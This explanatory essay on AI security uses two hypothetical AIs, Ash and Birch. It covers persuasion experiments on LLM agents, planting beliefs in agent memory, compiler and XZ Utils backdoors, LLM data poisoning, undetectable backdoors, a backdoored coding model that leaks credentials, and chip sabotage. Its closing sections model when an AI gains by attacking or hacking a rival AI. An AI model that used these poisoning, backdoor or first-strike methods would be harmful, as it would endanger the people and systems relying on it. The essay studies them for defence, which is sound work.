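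Opposing arguments make a large difference to where agents' views end up. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed language-model agents, built on four models from OpenAI and Google, in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 members, across 4,400 runs and 55 policy statements. With one persuader, 69 to 83 percent of agents in the sparser networks moved noticeably towards its position over ten rounds, compared with 22 to 52 percent in the densest network. When two persuaders argued opposite sides, agents ended close to the view that their underlying model held before the simulation began, and many swung back and forth on the way.

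Ash could use this by inviting a third mind to argue against Birch before any important decision. This would tend to return Ash to its starting view, which helps against manipulation but would also undo the effect of a good argument. The experiment is only a rough guide, because the researchers assigned each agent its initial opinion according to its place in the network, and an agent may give up an assigned opinion more readily than one of its own.

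The order in which minds speak can matter too. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three leading models discussed everyday moral dilemmas in more than 30,000 debates. GPT-4.1 was the least likely of the three to change its answer when the models answered at the same time, and the most likely to conform when they took turns. As models reached agreement, they began to appeal to the same values. A rival that could arrange to always speak first might influence such a model without improving its arguments.

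### AI persuading people

Research on human targets is better controlled and has followed people for longer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

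| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they did not improve significantly. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

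The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words a message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and a restricted one about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false.

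This somewhat supports Dai's view that attack is easier than defence, since making a claim takes less work than checking one. Ash could defend itself by accepting only a few claims a day from Birch and checking each one, though claims about what is worth wanting would be harder to check than claims about tariffs or crime.

Persuasion also changed what people did. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than the comparison group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. The stakes were tiny, and nobody in the experiments gave up a deeply held value.

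When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also become undetectable. Forgetting what they heard and returning to their old friends and newspapers may protect people's values better than skill at spotting bad arguments.

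A digital mind may not have that protection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) followed 1,473 agents after a hostile message had planted a belief in their memories. For up to 15 simulation steps, the agents kept both the belief and the instruction to spread it almost without exception. Fifteen steps is much less than ten months. An agent can also store a claim without acting on it, and these agents repeated the belief in only 69 percent of what they wrote later. But stored text doesn't fade, and an agent that rereads its notes each morning will see Birch's argument again in its original words.

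### Minds that can inspect and restore themselves

In the conversation experiments, an owner could have undone the damage completely by starting a new conversation, because talking to a language model doesn't normally change its weights. *Layered Mutability* (2026) studied agents that keep memories and can edit their own descriptions of themselves. If the owner reverses such an edit and also clears the memory, the model receives exactly the same input as one that never changed. The paper also set out to test whether memories gathered under the altered description would carry the change forward after the owner restores the original. If they do, Ash could not undo Birch's influence just by rewriting its own stated goals, and would also have to discard everything it had learned in the meantime.

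Training changes a model more lastingly than a conversation does. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models on reactions that a person with a particular belief might have, which changed the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The beliefs persisted when the models took on different roles. In most comparisons, models trained to believe they were worthless were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained to believe they were worthy. The training barely affected factual accuracy in two of the three models, and all of them still refused 94 to 100 percent of harmful requests, so an owner who tested only knowledge and safety would have missed the change. A digital mind that kept learning from its conversations would be more like these models than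 like a chatbot that starts afresh each time, and it would need a backup of its weights.

None of these experiments let the target use such a backup or examine itself. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* does show one way a mind might check itself for changes. After each round, the researchers asked every agent the same question and read the probabilities it assigned to seven possible answers. This revealed shifts that the agents rarely mentioned in their posts. Ash could test itself this way every week and compare the results with last year's. It would learn that its answers had changed, and perhaps whose messages had changed them, but would still have to decide whether the change was a mistake.

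An earlier copy could help to decide, but its verdict would depend on what Ash shows it. If the copy reads Birch's essay, it will probably react as Ash did. Suppose the essay would convert nine in ten of Ash's saved copies. If three copies judged it independently, the chance that all three would approve the change would be 73 percent (0.9^3). Copies share the same weaknesses, so the true figure would be closer to 90 percent. If Ash shows the copy only the outcome, for example that it now plans to give away a third of its power, the copy can't fall for the essay. But the copy will also veto changes that the essay would have justified, so Ash will again face Dai's problem of blocking its own moral growth. Ash could compromise by allowing small or reversible changes and requiring the earlier copy's consent for large ones that Ash couldn't undo.

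The experiments also left out the attacker's best method, which is to save the target's state and try a million messages on it, as Birch could with a stolen copy of Ash. The results probably overstate how easily an ordinary persuader could sway a digital mind, since the models held their opinions loosely and had no way to check themselves, but understate the risk from an attacker who can restore the target's saved state and try again. Nobody seems to have run the most relevant experiment, in which an attacker practises on copies of a target that guards its values using backups.

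A backup can only show Ash what has changed since Ash made the backup. If someone had tampered with Ash's values while building Ash, the earliest copy would have the same fault and approve of its effects.

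## Backdoors planted in code and training data

Ash did not build itself, so Birch may have tampered with it before it first ran, through a supply-chain compromise.

### A compiler that hid its own tampering

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave the classic example of a planted backdoor in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He had altered a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code, so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have found this change, so he made another. Whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it put both changes into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete both from the source code. After that, the altered compiler turned clean source code into another altered compiler, which also added the password to the login program.

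Ash could read every line of both programs' source without finding anything wrong. Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He warned that the same trick would be harder to find in the lower-level code built into hardware. Sutter (2025), in *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and “trusting trust”*, recommends Thompson's lecture to programmers who use AI. Sutter won't put AI-written code into a product unless he or an expert he trusts has reviewed and fully understood it. That rule is sensible, but the review would not catch a backdoor added by Thompson's compiler.

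David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a remedy he called diverse double-compiling, which needs a second, unrelated compiler. Suppose Ash has a compiler A, its source code, and an unrelated compiler T.

1. Ash uses T to compile A's source. The result, X, does what A's source says, although its machine code looks different from A's because T writes machine code in its own way.
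2. Ash uses X to compile A's source again. The result is Y.
3. Ash compares Y with A, bit by bit, having first checked that A reproduces itself exactly when it compiles its own source.

If A is clean, X and A follow the same source code, so they produce identical output from identical input, and Y matches A. Thompson's compiler would fail the test because Y is built from clean source, starting with T, which doesn't insert his backdoor, so Y lacks the backdoor that A contains.

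The test is reliable only if T doesn't contain the same trick. T may have bugs, or even other backdoors, as long as they don't affect how it compiles A. Compiling the same source twice must also give the same result, which won't happen if a compiler stamps the date on its output. A match proves only that the machine code corresponds to the source. If Birch had put a backdoor in the source itself, Y and A would both contain it.

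### The XZ Utils backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a set of data-compression programs that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work to the project for about two years and become one of its maintainers. Two versions released that February and March contained a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers.

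The packaged release differed from the public source code, so people reading the public code would not have seen the whole attack. Wheeler's method would not have helped, because the compiler had not been compromised. Comparing the package with the public code could have raised suspicion, but nobody seems to have done so in the five weeks before Freund's discovery. By then the backdoor had reached test editions of several Linux distributions, but few systems in ordinary use.

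Ash could check more than volunteers do by comparing every package with its source and recording how long each program takes to run, so that a half-second delay would stand out. But the attack also depended on a maintainer's trust in a helpful colleague, and Ash will want helpful colleagues too, so it could be deceived in the same way. Timing would reveal much less about a backdoor in a neural network, because the network normally does the same arithmetic whether or not the trigger is present.

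### Poisoned training data

A trained mind learns most of its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written code, so an attacker who can add examples can teach it extra behaviours. This is called data poisoning. Language models learn mainly from public web pages, which almost anyone can write.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to find out how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The larger models were generally trained on proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. Models of every size learned the trigger from 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

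For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 percent, which for this model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length. If the number needed stays constant, larger models are easier to poison, because their makers collect text from more places while the attacker's work stays the same. But Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and a backdoor that makes Ash subtly generous to Birch might take many more examples.

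Ordinary tests would probably miss the tampering. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned a partly trained model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Its scores on eight standard tests stayed within about one percentage point of the clean model's.

The researchers did not check whether later training removes the gibberish trigger from the models they trained from scratch, though they did check this for other backdoors.

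| Backdoor | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to German, 6.9-billion-parameter model | More ordinary text | Weakened slowly |
| Switch to German, same model | 2,000 examples of answering German questions in English | Almost gone |
| Switch to German, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 such examples | Worked less than 30% of the time |
| Obey harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B | 100,000 harmless examples | Almost gone |

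These results are encouraging, but in the second and third rows the defender already knew what the backdoor did and trained the model to do the opposite. Ash would not know which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues say that they have not tested realistic safety training and that earlier findings conflict. One group found that backdoors planted late in training survived standard safety training, especially in larger models.

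Ash's makers could also filter the data. If a filter catches 99 percent of poisoned documents, Birch has to publish 25,000 to get 250 through, and 25,000 similar documents are much easier to notice. Birch would therefore try to learn what the filter misses. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, imagines a state doing this to a coding agent. The state works out which data gets past the company's filters and floods public code collections with it. The agent then adds subtle flaws only to code that looks American, no more often than it normally makes mistakes. Souly and colleagues' results don't rule out this hypothetical scenario.

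### What an attacker who only supplies data cannot hide

Once Ash has seen a backdoor at work, it wants to know the rule that determines which inputs trigger the backdoor, because if Ash blocks only one trigger, Birch can use another. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning alone can't protect this rule the way a cipher protects a key.

Suppose Birch plants its rule with 10,000 examples, and the response it attaches to each one labels it as a trigger or a non-trigger. Training on these examples produces a model that can tell triggers from non-triggers. If Ash obtains 10,000 labelled examples of its own, it can run the same training and get a model that does this equally well. If the rule were too hard to learn from examples, the poisoned model could not have learned it either, and the backdoor would not have worked.

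Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models recognised new triggers and non-triggers with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Attacker and defender both scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing, even though the poisoned models had memorised most of their training examples.

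The hard part for the defender is getting the examples. Kaneko used an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers, then checked which of them set off the backdoor. This produced good enough examples when the trigger required up to eight separate phrases, but mostly failed when it required ten. If Birch saves a rare trigger for the day it attacks, Ash may see its first example too late.

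### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Birch has far more power if it does the training itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to build a program for approving loans. The company can later sell applicants a tiny change to their forms that guarantees approval. The paper describes two ways to do this that the bank cannot detect.

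In the first, the model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make. To find even one input that sets off the backdoor, the bank would have to forge a signature. The asymmetry that protects Ash's encrypted backups now helps the attacker, because Birch can sign an input in a fraction of a second, while Ash could search for billions of years without finding a valid signature. Seeing some signed inputs would not help Ash make another. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves it unchanged.

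This guarantee holds against a customer who can run the model but not inspect its weights. Someone who inspected them might notice the part that checks signatures. The XZ Utils backdoor had a similar weakness. Only the key's owner could use it, but Freund found it by analyzing the software.

The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. Some simple networks start with a layer of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, and otherwise trains the network exactly as the customer asked. Telling these numbers apart from random ones would require solving a lattice problem, the kind used in encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

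Suppose Birch's company sends Ash a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Even if the proof is valid, the model could still contain the backdoor, because Birch chose the random numbers used in training. Ash would have to supply those numbers itself or get proof of how Birch produced them.

The second method covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and anyone who sees one altered input beside the original can work out the key and use the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice-based version, an attacker without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does.

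Their own version works for deeper networks. It lets the key's owner take any input and make a very different one that the model treats as almost the same, which nobody without the key can do as efficiently. For example, Ash might treat a request for its whole battery like a request for a cup of water. The honest and tampered models are so close statistically that no test can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. A tester with that much power could still find such a pair of inputs, but could not reliably tell whether anyone had planted a backdoor.

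The proof requires the first layer to be random and fixed, and it limits how much later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. Today's language models don't meet these conditions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims to extend the 2022 guarantee to transformers, the networks behind language models, and tests it on image recognition. In one test, the trigger made a network label 93 percent of ships as trucks, compared with 33 percent for a clean network. Overall accuracy fell from 94 to 91 percent, which an owner might notice by comparing against a clean model, but most owners don't have one.

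An attacker could hide a whole capability in a model, not only a wrong answer. *AI Models Can Provably Hide Arbitrary Capabilities*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces, describes hiding encrypted neural networks in the weights of an ordinary model. The hidden network runs only when a secret trigger unlocks it. Further training, random changes to the weights and automated searches for the trigger all failed to bring it out. The demonstration hid a small program that predicts chemical reactions. If the method scales up, Ash could carry a skill or an instruction that it cannot read, however carefully it inspects its own weights.

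### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Suppose Ash has bought a program that adds numbers on a clock that runs from 0 to 99, so that 60 plus 70 makes 30. The program gives wrong answers on 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random, and Ash doesn't know which. Ash wants 37 plus 25, and worries that this might be one of the bad ones. It picks a random number, say 58, and asks the program three questions instead:

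1. What is 37 plus 58? The answer is 95.
2. What is 25 minus 58? The answer is 67.
3. What is 95 plus 67? The answer is 62, which is also 37 plus 25.

Each question is effectively random, so the program has a 0.85³, or about 61 percent, chance of getting all three right. If Ash repeats this with every number from 0 to 99 in place of 58 and takes the most common answer, it will be right about 99 percent of the time. The attacker gains almost nothing by corrupting "37 plus 25", because Ash asks that question in only two of the 100 rounds.

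Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2024 that similar methods work for machine-learning models when the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a straight-line relationship, a polynomial or a short series of yes-or-no questions. The proof assumes nothing about the model that Ash can't check, so it holds even against backdoors that no test can detect. Ash could use this for a program that forecasts solar output from sunlight and temperature, if the relationship is close to a straight line. It wouldn't help Ash decide whether to trust Birch, because that question can't be split into random questions whose answers can be combined to give the one Ash wants.

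Another method adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers, so small changes to an input have little effect. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed this in 2022 and warned that it fails if the attacker's changes are larger than the defender expected. Too much noise also makes the model useless on ordinary inputs.

### Coding models with hidden behaviour

Planting a backdoor in a model no longer requires a skilled laboratory. On 16 October 2026 Schneier quoted researchers who had planted one in a small open model, whose weights anyone can download and edit. They used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip, and said it cost almost nothing. They started with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, moved to one of 7 billion, and ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The model did ordinary work correctly, but when the backdoor's trigger appeared, it sent the project's credentials,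 such as passwords and access keys, to an outsider.

The model fetched its harmful instructions from a web address, so whoever controlled the address could change the model's behaviour months after release. A verified kernel that let the model contact only approved addresses would have blocked both the instructions and the theft, even if no one knew the backdoor existed.

Limiting connections would not help if the harm is in the work itself. The security company AISLE demonstrated this in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Its model repaired flaws correctly in both ordinary projects and Linux kernel code, but in the kernel code it also added one extra line, which in the demonstration only printed a harmless message. The model recognised the kernel from file names and coding style, so there was no secret trigger word for a defender to search for. A reviewer who read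 every change would have seen the line, though a subtler one could pass for a mistake.

### What Ash could rebuild

If Ash suspects its tools, it can rebuild them from a program small enough for a person to check by hand. In 2023, the developers of Guix, a system for building software, showed that they could build a whole collection of programs from a 357-byte seed. Each program in the chain builds a slightly more capable one, until the last can compile modern software. Ash could also run Wheeler's test and prove that its most important programs meet their specifications. It would still have to trust the proof checker, the specifications, and the computer it used. The Guix build also needed an existing operating system to run on.

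Ash would also have to resist shortcuts. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026), a researcher explains that coding agents accept software makers' instructions as true and install what those instructions recommend. The agents involved included ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. If such an agent were asked to rebuild its own tools, it could easily import a new backdoor while removing an old one.

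Ash remains the same mind if its compiler is replaced, but it may not if its weights are. It could train a successor on data it had checked, using random numbers that Birch couldn't choose. Several parties could generate these numbers together. Each seals a list of coin flips, everyone opens the lists at the same time, and Ash records for each position whether the number of heads is odd or even. The result is random as long as one party flipped honestly. But if Ash already has a backdoor, it might let the poisoned documents through its own filter. Even if the training goes well, Ash has to judge whether the successor shares its values, and a corrupted Ash would conclude that an honest successor was the corrupted one.

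Ash's copies would all share a backdoor that was there from the start, so Ash could instead ask three minds from different makers to approve any large decision. If Birch had a 10 percent chance of corrupting each one independently, it would control a majority only 2.8 percent of the time. But makers who train on the same public web pages could all pick up the same 250 documents. Ash would need minds trained on different data, or rules that limit the damage when all three agree, such as a fixed daily cap on the power that leaves its batteries.

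### Chips made by others

All of these checks run on a chip, and the chip may be part of the attack. In 2013 a group led by Georg Becker showed how a manufacturer could sabotage a random-number generator based on an Intel design by changing the electrical properties of a few transistors, without adding or moving any parts. The altered generator passed its built-in self-test and standard randomness tests, but an attacker would have to search only about 2^32 keys instead of 2^128. With its megawatt, Birch could try them all in about four billionths of a second. Even though Ash did the training itself, a more ambitious alteration might supply the specially chosen random numbers that the dishonest trainer needs. The group worked on a design and did not claim to have found such a chip on sale.

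Ordinary microscopes would not reveal this change. Other researchers showed in 2014 that an electron microscope could, but the examination destroys the chip. Ash could buy a thousand chips and take apart a hundred chosen at random. Ash would probably find the change in the first chip if the manufacturer had altered all of them, but would have only a 10 percent chance of finding it if the manufacturer had altered just one.

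Ash could catch many alterations by using chips from several independent makers and comparing their results. This is harder with the most advanced chips, because one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes most of them. Ash could run its small verified programs on older, simpler chips, which several factories can make and which are easier to inspect, and do most of its thinking on fast chips it trusts less. If it built its own factory, it would still have to check the software and chips in the factory's machines, which would come from other suppliers.

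## How security changes the choice between merging and staying separate

Ash can stay independent with imperfect defences, as long as they are good enough, and ready soon enough, that Birch does better by leaving it alone. If they aren't, merging on poor terms may still be better for Ash than being attacked.

### The race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race in a draft paper about how many powerful AIs are likely to survive. One AI starts before another, and both take the same time to become capable of attacking or defending. After that, three durations decide the outcome. Attack time is how long the leader takes to plan and carry out an attack. Defence time is how long its rival takes to complete a defence, and lag time is how far the rival is behind. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence, while a completed defence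 stops every attack. The leader therefore eliminates its rival when

attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose Birch is 15 days ahead of Ash, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. Ash completes its defence on day 18, twelve days before Birch could attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat these numbers as averages, with standard deviations of 3 days for Birch's lead and the attack time and 1 day for the defence time. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days. Birch therefore wins only if the timing is about 2.75 standard deviations better for it than average, which has a probability of about 0.003. In their opposite example, Birch is 60 days ahead, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, and Birch almost certainly eliminates Ash.

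A longer lag changes the first example quickly, even if the attack and defence times stay the same.

| Birch's lead | Chance that Birch eliminates Ash |
|---|---|
| 15 days | 0.3% |
| 20 days | 5% |
| 25 days | 32% |
| 30 days | 75% |
| 35 days | 97% |

The very low figure in the first row also depends on knowing the durations precisely. If the standard deviation of the attack time were 15 days instead of 3, Birch's chance with a 15-day lead would be about 22 percent. Nobody can estimate to within a few days how long an AI would take to disable a rival, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for producing probabilities.

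Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attackers will probably have the advantage at first. If attacking and defending take equally long, the leader still wins because the defender starts later. They expect defence to take longer than attack when both sides have little to invest, as in the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. The lag between leader and defender could be long if few projects are building such AIs, or if progress comes in unpredictable jumps. In one example, someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, puts the chance of elimination at 92 percent or more.

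Defence time depends on what Ash is protecting. Ash could encrypt a backup in minutes and install a verified kernel soon after somebody else had finished the proof. But nobody knows how to complete a defence against persuasion, and if Ash never finishes one, the inequality holds however long Birch's attack takes.

### Which assumptions matter most

In the simplest version of the model, the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AI choose whatever has the highest expected value, and find that the leader will usually still attack unless the penalty for failure is substantial. If a failed attack leaves the leader no worse off than not attacking, any chance of success makes attacking worthwhile. The AI that is behind has much less reason to attack, because the leader can disable it while it prepares.

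Uncertainty about who is ahead makes both sides more cautious, because an AI that might be behind is less likely to win and more likely to need a defence. Having more rivals has a similar effect, since an attacker must divide its resources among them and beat every one. If Birch had a 90 percent chance against each of ten rivals, and the contests were independent, it would beat them all only about 35 percent of the time.

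Assuming that a completed defence is permanent seems too generous to the defender. Ash's software changes, and a better flaw-finder next year may reveal weaknesses that this year's missed. Ash would have to win the race again whenever either side acquired a better tool. The model also leaves out the possibility that a partial defence lowers the chance of an attack succeeding, as most current defences do.

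The model's most important assumption for merging is that the AIs fight without bargaining. Two AIs could become one by agreeing to merge, but the model includes only elimination. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the assumption with the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational states ever fight when both lose something by fighting. His answers include private information that each side has a reason to misrepresent, and promises that one side would later have a strong incentive to break. They think both problems apply to rival AIs. The stronger AI would still gain by attacking after the weaker one made a concession, so the weaker one has little reason to concede. But they allow that an AI with much to gain from trade might keep its word.

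### When a first strike pays

The option of eliminating a rival can affect the choice to merge. Suppose Ash and Birch each hold 50 of the island's 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 units and leave the other 80 to the winner. If Birch strikes first and wins with probability p, it expects 80p units, compared with 50 if it does nothing. Birch therefore expects more from striking when p is above 50/80, or 62.5 percent.

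If Birch's chance is lower than that, Ash can safely stay separate without any agreement. With the attack and defence times from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's first example, Birch's chance stays below this threshold until its lead reaches a little over 28 days. The threshold depends on how much war destroys.

| Units that war destroys | Chance of winning that makes a first strike pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | over 50% |
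| 20 | over 62.5% |
| 40 | over 83% |
| 50 or more | no chance is high enough |

This is worrying for digital minds because an attacker who hacks a rival can take its hardware intact, as Bostrom and Shulman observed. If a successful break-in destroyed only 2 units, the threshold would be about 51 percent.

A failed attack may also lose Birch much less than in the illustration. Suppose Birch can try to break in secretly and would lose only 5 units if it failed. Attacking is then worthwhile if 80p + 45(1 − p) is more than 50, which requires only about a 14 percent chance of success. So Ash may gain more from being able to identify and punish an attacker than from another layer of protection. The threshold also depends on Birch's preferences. If each extra unit is worth less to it than the last, so that its satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, the original threshold rises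 from 62.5 to 79 percent.

If Birch's chance of winning is 70 percent, it expects 56 units from a war and Ash expects 24. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave Birch between 56 and 76 of the full 100 units. *Values handshakes*, a forum's reference entry on deals of this kind, quotes the writer Scott Alexander's example of one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. These two AIs would have similar reasons to avoid a fight, which risks destruction, diverts resources to weapons and may leave even the winner weaker.

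Ash could give Birch 16 units and stay separate, which would divide the gains from peace equally. But Birch would then hold 66 units, and it would gain from a war if its chance of winning exceeded 66/80, or 82.5 percent. The extra resources might raise its chance that far. A voluntary transfer doesn't solve this commitment problem, which Fearon described. Ash needs an agreement that Birch can't break, or a merger that leaves no separate rival for Birch to attack.

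### Building a successor together

Merging replaces the risk of war with risk in building the new agent. When Dai first proposed that AIs might merge, he thought checking a new AI while building it would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running. An existing AI can show its rival harmless code and run something else.

Tim Freeman, a contributor to the same early discussions, had suggested that an AI could prove what code it runs by rebuilding itself from scratch while its rival watched. In Dai's later adaptation, both AIs watch the construction of one new machine that runs code they have agreed on, then give it everything they own and shut down. Another participant described the same steps and added that the AIs could transfer their resources gradually.

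Each side is tempted to let the other hand over its resources first. Dai proposed writing the response to cheating into the new machine. If Birch fails to hand over its resources, the machine uses Ash's resources exactly as Ash would have used them, and it does the same for Birch if Ash fails. It carries out the agreement only if both transfer everything. Neither gains by holding back, because the machine treats the cheated side no worse than if there had been no merger.

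Participants in that discussion worked out which agreements such a machine could support. Each side submits a joint plan and a fallback. If the plans match, the machine carries them out, and otherwise it uses the fallbacks. An agreement is stable if it gives each side at least as much as that side could guarantee on its own. If Ash's defences can guarantee it 45 units, no stable deal gives it less, but if they can guarantee only 5, a deal that gives it 6 can be stable. Dai conjectured that AIs able to verify each other's code could achieve everything that merging allows, so two secure agents might get the same benefits while staying separate.

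Those results assume that the machine really runs the agreed code. One sceptic argued that source code can be faked, and that more advanced agents would find it harder to prove their goals to each other. He concluded that sufficiently advanced agents would go to war, though he later called this too strong. Another participant replied that an agent can know what is inside a successor it builds in a controlled environment. That is true of code the agent wrote itself, but Ash and Birch would each bring ideas, tools and data to the work. Ash would therefore still have to trust what Birch contributes, even though merging avoids the need to trust Birch as it is now.

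### What negotiations give away

Ash and Birch must agree on each side's chance of winning a war before they can build anything, because those chances determine the terms. One participant in the forum discussions argued that sufficiently rational agents would always manage this. The participant reasoned that war wastes resources, so the agents would exchange information, agree on the likely result and divide the resources accordingly. If Birch had a hidden weapon, Ash could promise it a larger share on condition that it proved the weapon existed.

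Others doubted it would be this easy. Even telling a rival that a secret advantage exists weakens it, and the advantage might be a way of cheating on promises. A weak side could exaggerate its strength or prolong the talks while it armed. One critic added that the two sides might have to show everything to a neutral judge that controlled all the relevant resources. That judge would amount to the merged AI, so they would have to build it before they could bargain about it.

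The participant who expected agreement also suggested that the rivals could fight a simulated war, or a real one confined to a tiny part of the universe, and accept the result as binding. A simulation is a poor idea for Ash, because using its real software would let Birch practise against it, much as Birch would with a stolen snapshot, and using a simplified version would reveal little about how a real war would go.

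Suppose that before the talks Birch has a 40 percent chance of winning, so Ash is safe. Birch then inspects Ash's defences and finds a weakness that raises its chance to 70 percent. Ash now needs the merger it was only considering. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein found that uncertainty about who is ahead makes both sides less likely to attack, and inspection can also end that uncertainty. They note that political scientists usually expect better information to prevent wars, but that it does so because the parties can make a bargain and keep it. If Ash and Birch cannot yet do that, Ash should reveal as little as possible until they can.

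Ash could reduce the exposure by letting Birch inspect the successor's code but not Ash's. It could also use a sealed program that compares their evidence and outputs only the proposed terms, but both would have to trust the program and the machine running it. Homomorphic encryption might let the program compare the evidence without decrypting it, though Birch could still learn something from the terms.

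### How much risk of a hidden flaw is worth taking

The jointly built successor may also carry a backdoor, and some backdoors can escape every efficient test even when the inspector has all the code. A gradual handover protects Ash from a partner that refuses to transfer its share, but not from a successor that behaves perfectly until it controls everything. Jointly generated random numbers and tools from unrelated suppliers would remove some opportunities to plant a backdoor. Birch might also keep a hidden copy of itself that knows the successor's whole design and all its weaknesses.

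How much of this risk Ash should take depends on what would happen without a merger. Suppose whoever strikes first has a 70 percent chance of winning, and each side is equally likely to strike first. Ash expects 56 units if it strikes first and 24 if Birch does, so 40 on average. A merger on equal terms is worth 50 units to Ash, or nothing if Birch has planted a backdoor. Ash should merge if it thinks the chance of a backdoor is below 20 percent.

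If Ash is already safe, it has 50 units without a merger, so it has no reason to accept any risk of a backdoor unless merging makes the two more productive. If cooperation would raise the island's total from 100 units to 110, Ash's half would be 55, and it should accept at most a 9 percent risk. Poor security therefore makes Ash willing to join a merger it would otherwise reject as unsafe. A rival that wanted to plant a backdoor would have reason to make Ash feel threatened first.

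### Merging to end a contest over values

Dai suggested that merging might also end a contest of persuasion, though on terms that favoured whoever was winning. Once Ash and Birch were one agent with agreed goals, neither would gain by persuading the other. He said the question of how AIs could merge securely was overly neglected.

In the earlier example of weekly persuasive messages, Ash has only about a 35 percent chance of still having its own values after a year. Although it owns half the island, it can expect only about 17.5 of the 100 units to serve its present goals by then. So Birch could offer a merger that gave Ash's goals a weight of about 0.18, and Ash might be tempted to accept.

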